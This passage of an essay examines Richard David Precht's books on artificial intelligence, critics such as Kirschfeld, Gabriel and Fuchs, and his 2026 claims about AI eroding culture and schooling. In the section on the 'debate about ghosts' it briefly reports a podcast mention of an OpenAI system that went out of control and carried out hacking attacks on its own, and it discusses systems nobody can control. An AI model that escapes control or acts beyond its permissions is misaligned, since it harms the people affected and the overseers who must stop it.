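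These are good examples of curiosity, but one would expect to find them at an institute that exists for basic research. One public institute can't refute a claim about *most* research, however many papers it publishes. Kirschfeld concedes that researchers in Cyber Valley, the alliance of science and industry to which the institute belongs, also work for economic gain, and that Daimler, BMW, Porsche and Amazon are probably looking for better products there. One of his examples of research without a primarily economic purpose, software that infers people's emotions from their faces, would be very useful to an advertiser or a police force.

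The passages Kirschfeld quotes do not support Precht's claim any better. In them, Precht gives no count of projects or budgets, and he moves from "nearly all" AI in one sentence to "solely" economic benefit in the next. He also does not distinguish the motives of those who fund research from the motives of those who do it. A company may fund a laboratory for profit while the people in it want to know how hands work. Precht's claim may be true of the funders, but it would then be little evidence of how the researchers view human beings.

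Kirschfeld finds it hard to understand how someone in Germany can write about AI without noticing Cyber Valley, which even the chancellor had visited. Precht didn't need to discuss Cyber Valley to attack the ideas of Silicon Valley's visionaries. But he also generalises to nearly all AI, and Kirschfeld's criticism holds for those general claims, because they have to take account of the research in Precht's own country.

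Kirschfeld makes a similar mistake about ethics. Precht had accused the "apostles of superintelligence" of ignoring a warning by the philosopher Günther Anders, who wrote that people believe they may, should and even must do whatever they can do. Kirschfeld answers that Cyber Valley has an ethics board whose members include a representative of the climate movement Fridays for Future. But that board examines projects in Cyber Valley, and Precht was writing about other people. Kirschfeld could have answered better by citing Precht's own first chapter, which shows that at least one of the apostles had clearly thought about the danger. There Precht quotes Bostrom's fear that an "intelligence explosion" could set the whole world on fire.

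Kirschfeld is wrong to write that Apple, Google and Facebook belong to information technology but not to AI. By 2020 Google had owned DeepMind, whose AlphaGo program Precht discusses, for six years, and Facebook had run an AI research laboratory since 2013. Kirschfeld himself lists Amazon among the members of Cyber Valley, so he knew that American internet companies did AI research. The mistake matters because he uses this division to argue that Precht's justified worries about personal data have nothing to do with AI.

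In the last ten pages Precht welcomes AI in medicine and AI that maintains factory machines. Kirschfeld asks, "Was denn nun?" ("Well, which is it?"). Precht explains that he had only touched on such uses because they don't bear on the meaning of life. That is a fair reason to treat them briefly, and he does mention better diagnosis in his first chapter. The factory example is consistent with his claim that AI is "solely" about economic benefit, since a company that automates its maintenance does so for profit, and something can be both profitable and welcome. Medicine is harder to square with that claim, and he should have dropped the word "solely".

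Kirschfeld is less patient with the book's answer to its title question, that the meaning of life is life itself, in the existential rather than the biological sense. He wonders whether this answer helps any reader, and by itself it probably doesn't help much.

Kirschfeld's most serious charge is that Precht encourages people who are already hostile to science, at a time when vaccination, genetic engineering and animal experiments were under attack. Kirschfeld offers no evidence that the book had this effect. Even if it did, that wouldn't show that Precht was wrong, because a correct criticism of AI companies might please the same people. Precht's preface is not hostile to medicine, and he credits politicians with discovering their responsibility for public health in the pandemic. Precht does not appear to have replied publicly to Kirschfeld.

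### Gabriel and Fuchs on the same question

Markus Gabriel, who had called Precht a performer without a theory of his own, holds a similar view of machines. In *Der Sinn des Denkens* (2018), Gabriel argues that thinking is a natural sense, like hearing or tasting. He says it depends on biological conditions, so it isn't data processing and nobody can rebuild it artificially. He was not writing about Precht, whose book came out two years later.

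Gabriel gives a reason why a machine would be unable to understand what it does, which Precht's remarks on AlphaGo do not. His critics can still ask which biological condition is decisive and why nothing else could serve the same function. But Gabriel also thinks that humans are in one respect a form of artificial intelligence, because history and culture shape their mental abilities. If he is right, Precht's opposition between people and AI is too simple.

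Thomas Fuchs, a psychiatrist and philosopher in Heidelberg, has also defended human beings against what he considers a reductive picture of them, independently of Precht. He is more concerned with how the picture affects people who believe it. He argues that if people think they are blindly steered and had better leave their decisions to AI, they lose the awareness of their own freedom that they need to deal with problems such as the ecological crisis. Precht complains that the debates about AI and the environment are entirely separate, and Fuchs suggests how they might be connected. Researchers could test the psychological part of his claim, for instance by comparing how much responsibility people take after reading different accounts of the mind.

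## The 2026 book on AI and culture, and the first responses

Precht published *Auserzählt? Wie künstliche Intelligenz die Kultur abschafft* ("How Artificial Intelligence Abolishes Culture") in October 2026, when AI systems could do far more than the ones he had described six years earlier. His publisher, Goldmann, announced the essay as a scenario for the end of intellectual self-realisation. Goldmann wrote that art, education and creativity used to give people meaning, but that now the machine's *Sofortness* (a half-English coinage from *sofort*, German for "at once") rules.

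Precht explained the reasoning in public that autumn. People learn to read, judge and create through effort, which they make because they can't get what they want without it. A pupil who wants to know why Rome fell might have to read two books that disagree, and she learns to weigh evidence while deciding which to believe. If a chatbot gives her a decent answer in three seconds, she has no reason to open either book and misses that practice. Machine-made pictures and songs also weaken the reason to learn drawing or music.

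He calls the result *Entgeistigung*, from *Geist*, which can mean mind, intellect or spirit. His example is his father, a well-read and highly creative man who wrote until dementia destroyed him, and who died on the day the book came out. Precht told Sichrovsky that the neuroscientist Manfred Spitzer had warned of "digital dementia" some 15 years earlier. He said this had since worsened into a "cultural dementia", in which people forget how to read and understand, abilities that democracy depends on.

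The comparison with dementia is moving but inexact. Dementia permanently destroys abilities that people would gladly keep, but someone who has let a chatbot write his letters for five years can start writing again, though probably badly at first. Precht also worries most about children, who would never learn these abilities rather than lose them.

Precht also gives the more ordinary examples of people no longer reading maps or doing sums in their heads. These show that people drop a skill once a device takes it over, but most of them get along fine without it. Precht needs a reason why judgement is different. A good one is that people may never notice they have accepted a wrong answer about a medicine or a war, whereas a driver with a faulty satnav notices on ending up in the wrong village. People also need judgement to decide when to trust the machine in the first place.

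The worry is also very old. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who feared that writing would make people forgetful and let them seem wise without being so. Writing turned out rather well, which is a reason to doubt Precht, but only weak evidence about chatbots. Chatbots answer questions, whereas a written text can't, as Socrates also complained, so readers still had to work things out for themselves.

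### From what AI cannot do to what it takes over

Precht opened the 2020 book with a remark by the French poet Paul Valéry that a cyclone can sweep away a city but can't open a letter or untie a knot. That was roughly his view of AI at the time. The book's cover text described AI as a new tool that people could use responsibly only if they knew its limits. In November 2026 he told Sichrovsky that AI was replacing simultaneous interpreters and even creative workers such as photographers and web designers. Goldmann goes further in its announcement, claiming that AI replaces storytelling, understanding and "being human itself".

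Precht did not present this as a change of mind in his reported remarks in July or in Passau, or when he explained cultural dementia to Sichrovsky. He said the development had got worse. That is partly fair, because the machines have changed more than he has. But he could also admit that in 2020 he, like many computer scientists, underestimated what better pattern recognition would achieve.

The old position and the new one are mostly compatible, because a system that lacks understanding can still do great damage to culture. An AI system may write a publishable story, and a publisher who wants to save the author's fee won't mind that the system doesn't understand a word of it.

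Goldmann's statement that AI replaces understanding conflicts with the 2020 book's claim that AI has hardly any understanding. If that claim is right, AI can't take over people's understanding and can only tempt them to do without it. Precht himself put it better in Passau, where he said that someone who receives information hasn't necessarily grasped anything.

Precht's earlier view of what makes people human raises a further difficulty. In 2020 he advised readers not to base their picture of themselves on reason, since people are above all sensitive and vulnerable beings. If so, a cleverer machine should not threaten anyone's humanity. He could answer that the new book extends the old one, because in his 2020 account people give their lives meaning by turning them into a story, and learn to do this from language and other people's stories.

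His argument about AI is harder to reconcile with his case for a basic income. In *Freiheit für alle* he rejected the suspicion that people would turn lazy if the state paid them unconditionally. Now he compares instant answers to *Schlaraffenland*, the land of plenty in German folklore, where people eventually do nothing but gorge themselves and let themselves go. If instant answers have this effect, an unconditional income might too. Precht could reply that money leaves people with plenty to do, whereas a chatbot does things for them. That distinction is reasonable, but he now expects AI to devalue some of the activities he wanted to free people for in 2018, such as criticism.

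Rüdiger Safranski, Precht's predecessor at ZDF, also published a short book on AI in 2026, *Die vierte Kränkung* ("The Fourth Humiliation"), which came third in BuchMarkt's *Bestenliste* (2026) for September. He is closer to the Precht of 2020, because he asks what AI cannot be (human, spirited and empathetic, as the science magazine Spektrum summarises it) and warns that people who humanise AI devalue themselves, as Schütt (2026) reports in *Rüdiger Safranski erklärt, wie wir die KI vermenschlichen*.

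### The "debate about ghosts"

In July 2026 Precht was a guest on the podcast *Apokalypse & Filterkaffee*. The host, Markus Feldenkirchen, brought up an OpenAI system that had got out of control and carried out hacking attacks on its own. According to Express, Precht replied that he had no "Terminator fantasies" and did not fear that an evil AI would one day enslave humanity. He thought the greatest danger was *kulturelle Versteppung*, the drying out of culture into steppe. People would be enormously rich in information and in other people's insights, he said, but would no longer connect any experience with them.

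Precht repeated this in November, when Sichrovsky asked whether AI would physically kill us. He considered the idea of AI maliciously turning on people a *Gespensterdebatte*, a debate about ghosts, but found it realistic that AI would take away some of the foundations of living together.

But in July Precht had also said that nobody knows exactly how AI learns, and that people may at some point be unable to control it. A system is dangerous, evil or not, if it pursues some goal, has access to things that matter, and is hard to stop. Feldenkirchen's example doesn't depend on malice either. Precht's argument about evil machines rebuts the danger shown in films, but not the more serious danger of a system nobody can control, which he partly accepts himself.

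He is much less relaxed about weapons. He said he was watching with "utter horror" as everyone talked of building more and more AI weapons, and he wants states to outlaw them as they have outlawed nuclear, biological and chemical ones. He doubts that this will happen before a serious accident. The biological and chemical bans are good precedents, since nearly all states have joined those conventions, but the nuclear ban is a poor one because no nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty.

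Sichrovsky also asked whether the heads of AI companies were warning of the end of the world as a bizarre kind of marketing. Precht thought not, and said they fear the pace of development, because investments are out of date on the day a new model appears, and the AI bubble could burst. He put investment at 2.6 trillion a year but named neither a currency nor a source, so it is best not to rely on the figure. He also gave no source for his statement about Microsoft's staff offer.

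His explanation doesn't depend on the exact sum, and it may well be why some companies would welcome a slower race. But it can't explain why people with no data centres to protect have given the same warning. Precht quoted one of them, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in 2020.

### Curiosity and schools

Precht and Lanz had already discussed how children use AI on their podcast around the beginning of October, according to the Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *„Das wird passieren“* (2026). On 10 November Precht made the argument in Passau, where a Bavarian media group gave him an arts award. He said that curiosity exists because many questions have no answer, and that if a source answers all of children's questions from an early age, real curiosity will eventually stop developing. News.at also reports his view that understanding requires talking things over with others and consulting several sources.

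He added that children no longer see why they should learn things. They can compose without reading music and make pictures without learning to paint. Skills that people developed over thousands of years thus become *Knopfdruckzeug* (push-button stuff), which he called a total devaluation.

Both claims are less certain than he makes them sound. Young children often respond to an answer with another "why?", so answers can feed curiosity as well as end it. A skill can also keep its value after machines become better at it. A computer beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and people still spend years learning chess. But chess players mostly play for the game's sake, so an illustrator who needs to sell pictures can't take much comfort from their example.

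When Sichrovsky mentioned that Austria's education minister was introducing lessons on AI, Precht called them "illusory nonsense". He said it takes less than an hour to tell children that they will become too dependent on AI to think for themselves. Meanwhile, he said, they leave exams to consult a phone hidden in the toilet, and AI does their homework, both sums and essays. He wants the education ministers of the German-speaking countries to meet and work out how to found schools anew. He argues that people invented schools to pass on knowledge that children could not get at home, but that schools should now teach understanding, preserve children's curiosity and train their judgement. He appeals to Wilhelm von Humboldt, the Prussian education reformer, who saw education as something people do with themselves and mature through.

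He is right that homework no longer proves much about the pupil who hands it in. But his goals support lessons on AI. A class that checks a chatbot's answer against two other sources is doing what he recommended in Passau, and it will need more than an hour. He has a better case if he only means lessons in operating the software, because the software changes every few months.

Exam results alone couldn't show whether Precht is right about curiosity, because a pupil can get better marks while losing interest in the subject, or the reverse. To test his claim, researchers would have to follow children for years and record how many questions they ask unprompted and how long they keep exploring a subject after getting a first answer.

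### Many interviews and little criticism

Precht's book went straight to number one in the week of 12 to 18 October, according to *Zeh, Precht, Groh und Hosseini starten auf Platz 1* (2026) in the book trade magazine Börsenblatt. Seven weeks after publication, reviews were still hard to find. Most of the readily available coverage was interviews and reports on his talks and podcasts, which mainly passed on his views. The report from Passau quotes nobody who disagrees with him. Sichrovsky did ask how anyone could realistically rebuild the schools, but he also brought up a "neoliberal" education minister and a shrinking university budget for Precht to criticise. There was little criticism of the book, and Precht does not appear to have replied to any.

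In July he had complained on *Lanz + Precht* that AI meant a fundamental upheaval of society "that we don't talk about". According to Express' *„Steile These“* (2026), he said that people discuss its economic success and far too little else, and that this silence breeds fear and panic, which help those who exploit them. The complaint is odd, since he talks about AI on his own weekly podcast, and a book whose title announces the abolition of culture is unlikely to reduce that fear. Hüffer's old complaint about television philosophy would serve him better, that there is plenty of talk but hardly anybody raises an objection.
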